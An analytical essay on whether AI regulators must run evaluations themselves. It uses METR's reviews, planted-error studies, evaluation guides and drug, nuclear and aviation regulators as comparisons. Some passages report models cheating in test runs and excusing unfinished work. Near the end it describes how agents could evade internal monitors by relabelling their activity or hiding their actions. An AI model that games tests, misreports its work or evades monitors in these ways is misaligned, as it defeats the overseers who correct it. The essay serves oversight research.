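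METR disputed several steps in the argument for that conclusion. Bowman and colleagues had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but thought that a model might learn not to write down simple thoughts, such as that it was being tested. If so, the tests of its behaviour might be less trustworthy than Anthropic supposed. Anthropic had also taken it as a sign of limited ability that outsiders could easily trick the model with hidden instructions, but METR gave this almost no weight.

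The most valuable correction came from a follow-up question. Developers can watch for bad intentions by reading the reasoning a model writes down, but this becomes less reliable if training has rewarded the model for reasoning that looks good. Anthropic first answered on the checklist that any such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. No reader could have found this in the draft, because Anthropic itself had not known it. METR published the checklist, so a regulator could ask other developers the same questions, but METR's staff had to judge for themselves which answers to pursue.

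Anthropic explained how it had estimated the growth in computing power between models, but METR had no way to verify the figures. METR also wanted to interview several employees who had not seen the company's official answers, but managed to interview only one, whose account was consistent with those answers. METR acknowledged that it took many of Anthropic's statements on trust, and that its process would not withstand a developer who tried to game it. Assessors who worked inside the company might be able to check more.

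METR's own testing played a larger part in its review of Claude Opus 4.6. While measuring the model's time horizon, METR had caught it cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for its predecessor, though the detection methods differed. This made METR doubt that Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour had caught everything. METR's staff had also noticed that the model often excused incomplete work, for instance by calling it "directionally correct". This looks like the skill at spotting problems that evaluators are said to gain through practice, although METR did not measure how often the model made such excuses.

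Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems. The experiment measured how well the model could carry out a secret side task without attracting attention, and the model had probably done worse than Anthropic reported. This slightly reassured METR about the model but slightly worried it about the other experiments.

METR relied partly on evidence from outside the documents. In a March 2026 summary of the review, it wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR (2026) also reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risk that models might automate research, and objected that the company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the evidence in that report, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk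 was very low, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Even experienced testers could not have reached a sound verdict from that report alone.

### Reviewers who missed planted errors

Nobody knows how many faults these critics missed, because there is no complete list of the faults in a system card. Medical journals solved this problem by deliberately putting errors in manuscripts.

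In 1998 Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a paper that the medical journal BMJ was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found two of the errors on average, and 16% found none. According to *The Peer Review Process*, nobody found more than five. The team also randomly varied whether reviewers knew the authors' names and whether they had to sign their reviews. Neither made a significant difference.

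Sara Schroter and colleagues published a larger study of this kind in 2008. They took three published reports of randomised trials, hid the authors' identities, and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. Between 418 and 522 BMJ reviewers reviewed each paper. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* adds that nearly a quarter of reviewers found one or none.

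Schroter's reviewers were in a trial of training, and some were trained after reviewing the first paper. The average number of errors caught still did not exceed three on any paper. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* considers this and similar trials and describes the results as mixed. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* concludes that training and mentoring have had little impact, and that reviewers' performance has even declined with time. Other research found slightly better reviews from people under 40 and from those trained in epidemiology or statistics.

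As the fourth premise predicts, reviewing experience did not make people noticeably better at reviewing. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition suggest that this may be because journals rarely tell reviewers which errors they missed. But the experiments fit the rest of the argument less well, because many of the reviewers did medical research and the group still missed about two-thirds of the major errors. Nobody gave the same papers to people who had never done research, so the results do not show how much research experience helped.

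A regulator has advantages that these reviewers lacked. Journal reviewers usually fit the work around another job and write a single report. They seldom have the data or the code, as *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out, so they can't check the most important parts of an analysis. A regulator's staff could spend weeks on one report, put questions to the developer and ask for the transcripts. They could also read in teams. If each reader independently had a 29% chance of spotting any given error, four readers would together catch about 75%. In practice readers tend to notice the same obvious errors, so the gain would be smaller. OpenAI had three engineers read every problem in SWE-bench Verified, and they still let many faulty ones through.

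Regulators have another disadvantage compared with medical reviewers. Medical research has textbooks that set out how to run a trial, so Schroter's team could call an omission an error and expect other doctors to agree, but AI evaluators still dispute how many attempts a model should get. Stein-Perlman's main complaint about the AI companies was that their conclusions don't follow from their results, and reviewers often miss this problem even in medicine. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes another experiment with a fictitious paper, in which 68% of reviewers missed it.

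### What a report has to contain

Reviewers are also poor at noticing what a report leaves out. In one set of randomised trials, they noticed only a fifth of the gaps in reporting, according to *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*. Checking a report against a list of required contents can reveal omissions that readers would otherwise miss.

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, drew up such a list for AI from 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. They recommend that a report state who the evaluators were and what they know, what they tested and why, and how they did it. It should describe their access to the model and the time, money and computing power they had, and disclose who chose and paid them and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. Throughout, the evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions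 and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 if it was absent, 1 if the report covered it minimally and 2 if the report covered it fully. The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on the limitations of the evaluation (1.30), what the evaluators had tested (1.25) and how they had tested it (1.15). Access and resources averaged 0.35, with seven reports covering them minimally and 13 not at all. Who chose and paid the evaluators averaged 0.15, with three reports covering this minimally. Twelve reports described the evaluators' expertise, and three described their background.

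These scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the evaluation was. A team that admitted it had no outside review, and explained why, would get full marks for that item. People who know from practice what matters in an evaluation do not necessarily write it down. Among experienced testers, METR's three reports scored between 0.78 and 0.89, about the same as OpenAI's system cards, and one from the UK's AI Security Institute scored 0.67. Two later government reports scored 1.25.

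STREAM, a reporting standard from 2025, focuses on tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, the subject of Righetti's critique. Developers who follow it explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared recent model reports with the standard and recommended more transparency where reporting was still limited.

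Experience in medicine suggests that a reporting standard will help only slowly. CONSORT, an agreed list of what a trial report must include, has existed since 1996, and leading journals endorse it. Yet *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an analysis of 463 abstracts from five such journals, which found that the abstracts met 67% of CONSORT's requirements. A regulator could get more complete reports than journals do if it refused to consider incomplete ones.

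### Lack of skill and lack of information

A reader's failure supports the argument from tacit knowledge only if it came from a lack of skill, but most of the failures in the AI cases came from missing information. Righetti could not interpret the Gryphon score because OpenAI had not published an expert's score, and Stein-Perlman could not explain the RE-Bench gap because neither he nor the public had access to both set-ups. A more experienced reader with the same information would have failed too.

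The planted errors are different, since the paper contained everything a reviewer needed to find them. Reviewers missed them because of their own limits, but not clearly for lack of tacit knowledge. The rules of a good trial are written down, and a reviewer may know them all but read too quickly to notice that the trial broke one.

There is some evidence that testers have a skill others lack. METR's staff recognised a model's excuses from watching it work. They also suspected that a scaffold which ran Opus 4 a thousand times and took a vote might get better results from it than Anthropic's tests had. But nobody has checked whether they are right about such things more often than a well-informed reader would be, and much of METR's advantage came from having its own results.

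The successes of Righetti and Stein-Perlman show that people who only read can find serious faults, but not what an ordinary official would find. Many people must have read the same system cards without publishing anything. Stein-Perlman believed his website was close to the only analysis of its kind. Both men also knew people in the field, so they are better examples of Collins and Evans's interactional expertise than of judgment from papers alone.

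How much people learn about judging evaluations from reading reports seems to depend on whether anyone answers their questions. METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report and dropped three of its objections after hearing the replies. For example, it had suspected that Anthropic should have published a score from a test the company considered unreliable, but then learned that the score was low. A reviewer who gets such answers learns which suspicions were justified, as a tester does after a rerun, but has to trust the developer's account. Journal reviewers and outside critics rarely get any answer.

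An experiment could test whether readers miss faults because they lack information or because they lack practice. Researchers would choose evaluations whose faults auditors have already listed, then give some readers only the report and others the task files and transcripts as well. Half of each group would have run evaluations before. If the experienced readers found more faults even among those with the full materials, practice would have taught them something that disclosure can't replace. SWE-bench Verified would be suitable, provided the researchers excluded anyone who had read OpenAI's audit.

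## Guidelines, shared software and AI assistants as substitutes for experience

The fifth premise is that no manual, contractor or software can replace the skill that people gain by running evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, argued in *We need a Science of Evals* that the field needs rigorous scientific processes if company policies and laws are to depend on its results. Government institutes have moved in that direction by publishing checklists, releasing their testing software and using AI models to read transcripts. Whether these can replace experience depends on which of an evaluator's decisions they settle.

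### AISI's elicitation checklist

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as "part science, part craft". The institute found that elicitation methods were often inconsistent and transferred poorly between models or tasks, which made it hard to build on earlier work. Over two months, its Science of Evaluations team wrote a checklist for all of AISI's testing teams.

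Much of the checklist would suit an experiment in any field. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep tuning data separate from test data. They also report failed attempts in a shared format so that colleagues don't repeat them. Someone who had never run an evaluation could follow most of these rules, and an outsider could check from the records whether a team had followed them.

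The guidance on craft is harder to follow. Teams should detect and fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses outside tools properly, and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help, such as having the model reason step by step. A beginner learns from this what to attempt, but a team still has to recognise which failures are egregious and decide when it has exhausted a set of techniques that nobody can list in full. AISI treats the more intuitive and creative parts of elicitation as "evolving norms", which its community of testers shapes and a working group coordinates. Collins would call this collective tacit knowledge, which members of the group can pick up from each other but an outsider cannot get from the checklist.

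AISI cites research in which elicitation improved a model's performance as much as training it with five to twenty times more computing power would have. Most of that gain may come from techniques that are easy to write down, such as giving the model tools and asking for step-by-step reasoning. In METR's early tests, further work on a decent scaffold added little, which is consistent with this. If so, a checklist could give a beginner most of the average benefit, though it would not help them find an unusual trick that mattered for one dangerous task.

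### The American and international guides

In January 2026 CAISI, the American testing centre at NIST, published a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, and asked for comments. CAISI's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the guide as preliminary best practice for tests that software can run and score. The guide is mainly for the technical staff who run such tests, and CAISI suggested that the tests may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

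Later in 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, finished its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network based it on the NIST draft and wrote it for outside evaluators, including new ones. The table compares the two documents.

| Topic | How the network's guide relates to the NIST draft | What the network asks evaluators to do | What evaluators still have to judge |
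|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Covers what NIST calls "performance optimisation", with added advice from AISI | Tune on separate tasks and record every change | When to stop |
| Grading | Follows NIST's principle that results must be comparable | Score every model in the same way, and check model graders against human grades | How many grades to check and how much disagreement to accept |
| Transcript review | Refers readers to separate papers by CAISI and AISI | Read failed and odd runs, sort the faults into categories, and use software when there are too many to read | Which runs look odd |
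| Interpreting results | Leaves this out, whereas the NIST draft has a part on analysis and reporting | Report the uncertainty in the score | What the score means for the decision |

The agreement between the guides is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are closer to one view that several institutes accepted than to independent findings. CAISI hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST wrote afterwards that the preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts.

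The network's written rule for separating tasks can both help and mislead a beginner. The network advises evaluators to set aside two to five tasks for exploration, use 70–80% for tuning and keep 20–30% for the final score. A beginner who follows the rule avoids tuning on the final tasks, which the network considers one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. But on a test with 40 tasks, the final set might contain only ten, and a score of 50% would then have a margin of error of about 32 points, compared with 16 points on all 40. The network warns that its percentages are a rule of thumb and recommends calculating how many tasks a test needs, so a newcomer who read the whole guide and knew some statistics could avoid this problem without having run a test before.

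The network's advice on records would help readers most. It asks evaluators to write down each change to the prompts or settings, with its reason and effect, including the changes they dropped. This resembles the record of failed runs that Collins wanted physicists to publish. A regulator with this record could see whether the score was still rising when the team stopped. The network sets no stopping rule, but a reader could judge from the record whether the team stopped too soon, perhaps as well as the team could. The record would not show techniques that nobody on the team thought of.

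The network recommends comparing a model grader's marks with human marks on a representative sample, and perhaps using several graders or rubrics. It also warns that automating can push evaluators to test abilities that a machine can easily score instead of the ones they care about. A team that knows this still has to work out which abilities its own test neglects.

Writing a rubric takes skill too. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, describe the 12 weeks that one of them spent with a university team building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. The teaching consultants who helped the team were experienced educators, but they struggled to design grading criteria because they knew little about AI, and they ended up writing the criteria with the developers. This was one small project, but it suggests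 that a good rubric combines knowledge of the subject with knowledge of how models behave. Graders with less of either can then use the rubric, and so benefit from some of its writers' skill.

The advice on transcripts depends more on experience. The network tells evaluators to focus on failed runs and anomalous outputs, but spotting an anomaly requires knowing what a normal run looks like. CVE-Bench's developers became suspicious of their hacking test because agents were succeeding too consistently. Someone without expectations about the task would probably have welcomed those results. Reading mainly failures would also miss answers that a lax grader accepted. The network recommends software that scans for cheating, which would catch some of those.

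After the San Diego meeting, AISI reported that members agreed that whole AI systems should be tested as well as models, but that the field had not settled on how. The network's guide leaves out tests of agents, where much of the skill is in choosing a scaffold, and refers readers to the NIST draft, METR, and Zhu and colleagues. In August 2026 NIST released another draft, AI 200-2. It gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own evaluations, according to *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from ANSI, the American standards body.

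These guides offer less to people who only read results. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to acknowledge non-technical readers, since evaluation results increasingly feed into certification, regulation and insurance. The most useful advice for such readers may be the French institute's, which AISI summarises in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision their work will inform and what results would change that decision. Righetti and Stein-Perlman put almost the same question to the AI companies.

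### What a consensus of experts can establish

Evaluators have also tried to write down good practice by asking many experts what they agree on. In a Delphi study, a panel answers questions anonymously over several rounds. After each round the organisers show the panel a summary of the answers, and they stop when the answers converge or clearly won't. Anonymity keeps panellists from deferring to the most senior expert.

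In June 2026 a group called Evals-Consensus published guidance developed through a Delphi process and a public consultation. The guidance recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations, according to the monthly newsletter AI Evaluation Digest (*2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest*, 2026). Individuals and organisations from around the world signed a statement of support.

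A Delphi study shows that experts agree, not that their advice works. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes confusing the two as the most common failing of papers that use the method, and recommends that they report how the organisers chose the experts, how many dropped out, and what counted as agreement. The material that goes into the first round also matters. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a review of evaluation practices whose results went into a Delphi process on evaluation standards. Two reviewers worked on each step of the review, but the team acknowledged that it relied on subjective judgment and may have under-represented new or marginal views.

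A Delphi process is also a poor way to collect tacit knowledge. It keeps what most of the panel can put into words and accept, so it tends to lose a technique only three people know or a suspicion someone can't explain. Consensus guidance does show a regulator which practices evaluators in general respect, something it could not learn from individual papers. Outsiders who read Joseph Weber's 1996 paper on gravitational waves had no such guidance.

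### Inspect and the Engineering Playbook

In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, free software for setting up, running and scoring tests of AI models. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations. METR has built its own testing platform on Inspect, and CAISI uses Inspect to run its evaluations. AISI has since added the Engineering Playbook, a five-part guide that covers the testing software, the isolation of untrusted code, connections to model providers, the researcher's working environment, and the computing power needed to run very large models.

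According to AISI, much of this work is invisible and rarely documented, and every team that attempts serious evaluation has had to develop it from scratch. This is relational tacit knowledge in Collins's terms. AISI explained it and published the code, so this part of the skill is no longer tacit.

Shared software prevents several of the faults that accidentally lower scores. A team that writes its own program to send questions to a model may mishandle errors or cut off instructions. A program that many teams use is more likely to have had such bugs fixed, and Inspect keeps detailed logs that a team can search for the rest. According to AISI's announcement, Apollo Research stopped using its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect, which Apollo said had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". This shows that Inspect saves work, but not that it made Apollo's scores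 more accurate.

The software cannot correct a badly designed test. If one of the ready-made evaluations has a wrong answer key, every team that runs it will get the same wrong score, and their agreement may look like confirmation. The leaked test examples in TAU-bench could have had this effect, because they were in a scaffold that came with the benchmark.

Shared software also does not guarantee that the model is working properly. The company that hosts a model may run a compressed version or set it up wrongly, which lowers the score without any obvious sign. The network suggests comparing results on the exploratory tasks with the developer's published scores, but that check is weak with only two to five tasks. If the developer reports 80% and the faulty version scores 60%, the faulty version would still get at least four of five tasks right about a third of the time, with one attempt at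 each. The check also makes the developer's figure the standard for judging an outside test, which is risky if the developer's elicitation was poor.

### AI models that read transcripts

Reading transcripts is the best way to find many faults, but there are too many transcripts to read them all. At 10,000 words each, the 6,390 transcripts from AISI's earlier study would take a person reading 250 words a minute about 4,260 hours, or more than two working years.

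CAISI had the same problem and gave much of the work of reading transcripts to AI. NIST describes a system, built on Inspect, in which language models score each transcript for cheating. Their instructions include a rubric that lists the known ways to cheat on that benchmark. People have to find those ways first, so the rubric passes on what experienced staff have already noticed and helps least with a shortcut that nobody has seen before. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI called for evaluators to work together on shared tools and practices, particularly because agents now work on longer tasks.

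Most evidence on how accurate AI reviewers are comes from related kinds of work. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the AI-assisted review found fewer broken tasks than the engineers did, and was much less likely to name weak tests as the main fault. But a researcher made the final decisions in that review, so its results don't show what AI would find alone.

TRACE, a method described in the June digest, grades the reasoning a model writes down instead of its final answer. The grades correlated at 0.74 with whether the answer was correct, so they accounted for about 55% of the variation in correctness. On some chemistry questions, a Claude model reasoned well from a false premise and reached a wrong answer, yet scored 0.86. An AI reviewer that judges an argument by its coherence can miss an error in the first step, and so can a human reader who doesn't know the chemistry.

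AI may also be able to get information from a transcript that no person could. The same digest covers a preprint on training models to predict, from the reasoning in a single run, whether the tested model would give the same answer again. If this works widely, a regulator could estimate how stable a result is without paying for more runs.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the 6,390 transcripts (about 128) contain cheating, and that a scanner catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs. It would flag 115 transcripts with cheating and 313 without. Staff would have to read 428 transcripts instead of 6,390, and about 27% of the ones they read would contain cheating. They would still need to be able to tell cheating from an honest but unusual solution.

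### Who can check the checker

The network wants evaluators to check AI scanners against human labels on a representative sample. When faults are rare, a small sample gives little evidence of how many the scanner misses. In the invented example, 100 random transcripts would include about two with cheating, so a scanner that never flagged anything would agree with the human readers about 98% of the time. The scanner in the example missed 13 cheating runs among the 5,962 it passed, so a person would have to read about 460 of those to find one.

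Medical journals solved a similar problem by planting errors in papers. Evaluators could put known cases of cheating into a set of transcripts and count how many the scanner caught. This would measure the miss rate with far less reading, although invented cheating may be easier to recognise than the real thing.

The human labels need checking too. Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology simulated ratings based on five real datasets about offensive or unsafe text. The usual three to five raters per example were often too few, and capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. Having a few people rate many examples worked better when the aim was only to match the majority's verdict. Whether a model copied an answer is mostly a question of fact, so a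 few readers per transcript may be enough. People will disagree more about whether it gave up too early, so a single reader's label on that is a poor standard for judging a scanner.

People who check an AI's work may also defer to it. The Hindustan Times opinion column *Human gold standards are built, not given* describes an experiment in which crowdworkers labelled text with or without an AI's suggestions. The suggestions did not make the workers faster, but did make them more confident and moved their answers closer to the AI's. The same AI then scored higher when researchers tested it against the labels made with its suggestions. People who check a scanner should therefore judge each transcript before they see the scanner's verdict, as OpenAI's engineers did when they reviewed SWE-Bench Pro.

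An AI checker may also favour models like itself. According to the June digest, a benchmark called EUDAIMONIA tested 22 models for behaving like clingy companions, and a Claude model made every judgment. Claude models came first in four of the nine categories. They may have deserved to, but a reader can't tell until a different model or human raters grade the same answers.

Checking a scanner therefore still requires experienced people, but far fewer than reading every transcript would. A few skilled readers could label a sample or plant faults, and regulators in several countries could then use the same scanner. The readers would have to repeat the check as new models found new ways to cheat.

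### Whether a beginner can use the guidelines

Guidelines like these may transfer skill to people who lack it, as the network intends when it writes for new evaluators, or they may make full sense only to people who already have the skill and use them as reminders. Ryle's argument about rules supports the second possibility, and so does the British laser builders' failure to build a working laser from written sources alone.

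The guides contain both kinds of instruction. Anyone can keep tuning tasks separate or record the model's version, but a beginner told to investigate "substantial discrepancies" will not know which ones are substantial. Worked cases could help, such as ordinary differences between two teams' scores shown beside a few that were caused by a fault. The psychologists' experiments with worked examples suggest that beginners would learn more from these than from a rule alone.

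The laser builders also faced a different problem from new evaluators, because each had to assemble the device from parts, working from an article and some diagrams. An evaluator can download the same software that AISI uses, with the tests and settings already in place. If the British laboratories had received a working laser by post, they would still have had things to learn about it, but they would not have spent months getting their first one to fire.

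To measure how much beginners learn from the guides, researchers could ask them to draw out the hidden abilities of password-locked models, give half of the beginners AISI's checklist, and compare both groups with experienced testers. If the beginners with the checklist did nearly as well as the experienced testers, the fifth premise would be wrong for that part of the work.

Even if they did much worse, the software would still weaken the argument for practice in another way, because it lets people practise with less time and expertise. A regulator's new staff can run one of the ready-made evaluations, change a prompt and see how the score changes without first building the systems that AISI spent two years developing. An official who spends part of the week on it may now be able to get practice that once required a specialist team.

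## How much testing a regulator needs to do itself

The argument's conclusion that a regulator must run evaluations itself leaves open how many of its staff must do so, how often, and what kind of testing would teach them what they need. Someone could accept all five premises and still think it would be enough for a dozen people to run modified versions of other teams' tests.

### Seven degrees of involvement

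| What the staff do | What they could learn to judge | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Read reports | Whether the model is current, the sample large enough and the claim no broader than the test | A few days per report |
| Question the testers | Which omissions matter, and why a team stopped when it did | Time on both sides, and enough authority to get answers |
| Regrade transcripts | Grading errors, refusals, cheating and runs that ended early | Access to the records, and people who know the subject |
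| Rerun the developer's test | Whether the reported score holds up | Access to the model, computing power and a secure place to run it |
| Vary the test | How far the score moves with a new prompt, tool or scaffold | The same, plus skilled engineers |
| Design new tests | Whether a task is a good stand-in for the danger | Months of work with subject experts, and upkeep as models improve |
| Work inside the company | Whether its systems work as its documents describe | Vetted staff, legal agreements and a risk of leaks |

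Regrading is probably the most useful testing for the effort it takes. If a model cheated in 5% of its runs, a reader of 60 random transcripts would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. At 10,000 words each, the transcripts would take about a working week to read. If the model cheated in only 0.5% of runs, the chance would fall to about 26%. A week's reading can therefore expose a common fault but can't rule out a rare one, and the reader still has to be able to recognise cheating.

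An exact rerun teaches staff a limited amount because it repeats errors in the test setup. For example, if the software cut off the instructions the first time, it will cut them off again, and the two scores will agree. A rerun does catch a lucky result, a mistake in the records, or a hosting company that has swapped the model. Staff learn about elicitation by changing something and seeing what happens. Designing a new test mainly teaches them about the danger it is supposed to represent.

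No regulator could do all this for every model. UK AISI allowed at most two weeks for a standard round of tests. At two weeks per model, a team working without a break would test about 25 models a year in its own area of risk. Any regulator will have to base some decisions on other people's tests, as regulators in older industries do.

### Drug reviewers who reanalyse other people's trials

Companies run the trials of their own drugs, and reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decide whether the results justify approval. Companies submit data on each patient, and the FDA, in its *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide*, also asks for the programs that produced the main results. A reviewer can recalculate the results, then change an assumption, for example by counting dropouts as treatment failures, and see whether the drug still looks effective.

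Having all the data can matter more than skill. In 2000 the medical journal JAMA published the first six months of results from a trial of the painkiller celecoxib, which seemed to cause fewer serious stomach ulcers than older drugs. The FDA's reviewers had the results of the full, longer trial, and by its end this advantage was no longer statistically significant. Even JAMA readers who had run many trials could not have seen this in the article.

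The diabetes drug rosiglitazone was a harder test of the reviewers' judgment. Its maker, GlaxoSmithKline, had run a trial called RECORD that found no overall increase in deaths and hospital stays from heart disease and strokes. In 2010 Thomas Marciniak, an FDA medical officer, went through individual patients' records and found about a dozen apparent heart problems that the trial had not counted. His colleagues disagreed about how much this mattered. The FDA restricted the drug and required the company to have outside scientists regrade the trial. Marciniak may have been right about particular patients, but a Duke University team regraded the trial and got nearly the same result, and in 2013 the FDA lifted most of the restrictions. An official who regrades AI transcripts could also find real faults that barely change the score.

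Drug reviewers learn how their decisions turned out, but slowly. Downing, Shah and colleagues reported in JAMA in 2017 that 71 of 222 new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 later had a safety event, such as a withdrawal or a serious new warning. Half of the first events came more than four years after approval. Rare side effects seldom appear in a trial, so a new warning doesn't mean the reviewer made a mistake.

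The FDA is the best counterexample to the strong form of the argument, since its reviewers have judged trials for decades without running them. But many reviewers are doctors or statisticians who did research before they joined, and the standards for a good trial are more settled than those for a good AI evaluation. Nobody seems to have compared FDA reviewers with similar people who still run trials.

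### Reactor reviewers who do their own calculations

A company that wants to build or change a nuclear reactor has to calculate what would happen in accidents such as a cooling pipe breaking. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks the calculation against a published manual, the *Standard Review Plan*. For some questions, NRC staff also run their own calculations as a check, using computer codes that national laboratories developed for the agency. The 1974 law that created the NRC gave it a research office, so Congress evidently did not want it to depend entirely on the industry's figures.

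A confirmatory calculation resembles varying an AI test. The staff model the same plant with a different code and their own assumptions, and if the answers differ by more than they expected, they ask the company why. The NRC and its foreign counterparts also take part in international standard problems, exercises in which teams predict an experiment's outcome, sometimes before seeing the results, and then compare their predictions with what happened. AI institutes could run similar exercises quickly, because an evaluator can often get a score the same day they predict it.

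But the NRC's staff could not learn from its codes which accidents to worry about. In the 1970s the regulator and the industry concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. In March 1979 the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a valve that had stuck open, the operators misread the signs, and part of the core melted. The presidential commission under John Kemeny criticised the preoccupation with large breaks, which had drawn attention away from smaller accidents that develop slowly and depend on what the operators do. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, had learned of the danger by investigating a similar valve failure in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. He had been pressing the agency about it, and took his concerns to two commissioners a week before the accident.

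The NRC also stations resident inspectors at every operating power plant, but they did not prevent a near-disaster at Davis-Besse in 2002. Workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining still held in the pressure. The NRC had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but then let the plant run until February. The agency's inspector general concluded that it did so in large part to spare the owner expense.

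### What the aviation authority did not know about the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do many of the checks needed to certify an aircraft, under its supervision. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. At the time, about 45 FAA staff supervised some 1,500 Boeing employees doing delegated work.

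*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot called the outcome catastrophic. Certification guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but Boeing did not pass the result on to the FAA. In 2019 an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

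The case supports testing by the regulator mainly because a test can produce evidence that a company has kept back. It also seems to fit the argument for practice, since the regulator handed over the checking, lost track of the details and missed a deadly fault. But a more experienced FAA engineer with the same documents would probably have missed the ten-second result too, because it was not in them. An FAA pilot who tried the same failure in a simulator would have had a good chance of finding the problem. In AI, the strongest equivalent of that missing evidence is the record of how a developer elicited a model, which outsiders rarely see.

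The FAA also responded too weakly to a danger its own analysts had recognised. After the first crash, they estimated that the fault would cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software, and the second crash came about three months after the assessment. The committee described other cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour.

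FAA pilots flew the redesigned aircraft themselves before it returned to service in November 2020. The following month, Congress passed a law that bars the FAA from delegating critical findings until the agency has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

None of the three agencies has published how often its reviewers were right, so their histories can't show whether practice sustains judgment. The failures mostly came from missing information, a poor choice of what to examine, or managers who did not act on what their staff knew. More practice might have helped with choosing what to examine, since people who vary a test sometimes find a danger nobody planned to look for. AI evaluations are also far easier to repeat than a drug trial or a reactor accident.

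### Evaluators inside the company

A model's danger depends partly on how the company that built it uses and monitors it. Apollo Research, which has been preparing to work inside developers, argued this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It said that tests of the finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

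*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements that give independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. METR carried out the first in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and an agent could avoid it by changing a single setting to relabel its activity. METR considered the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

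This is the clearest case in AI of an outsider who needed inside knowledge to find a fault, but the knowledge was not necessarily tacit. The flaw can be explained in one sentence to anyone who knows how the labels work. Anthropic's engineers had the inside knowledge but had not noticed the flaw, whereas METR's evaluator had just acquired that knowledge and was looking for ways to get past the monitors. Nobody knows whether a less experienced attacker with the same access would have found the flaw in three weeks.

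Charnock and colleagues discuss tacit knowledge mostly in relation to the developer's staff. People who build safety systems may know things that no document records, and evaluators can learn these things by interviewing them, watching demonstrations or attending meetings. Evaluators can also test the systems to see whether safeguards work in practice, and read documents to find out whether the company's own tests used weak attacks or skipped part of the system. But staff may censor themselves in front of an evaluator, a live test may set off false alarms, and a court can sometimes order the release of documents that a company has shared. The team recommends combining access to staff, systems and documents, so that evaluators can check what people tell them against what the systems do.

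METR and Redwood Research also worked inside OpenAI in the summer, where they investigated for six days how agents had behaved in the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a separate pilot, to which each organisation sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI told them that it had fixed the flaws in its live safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

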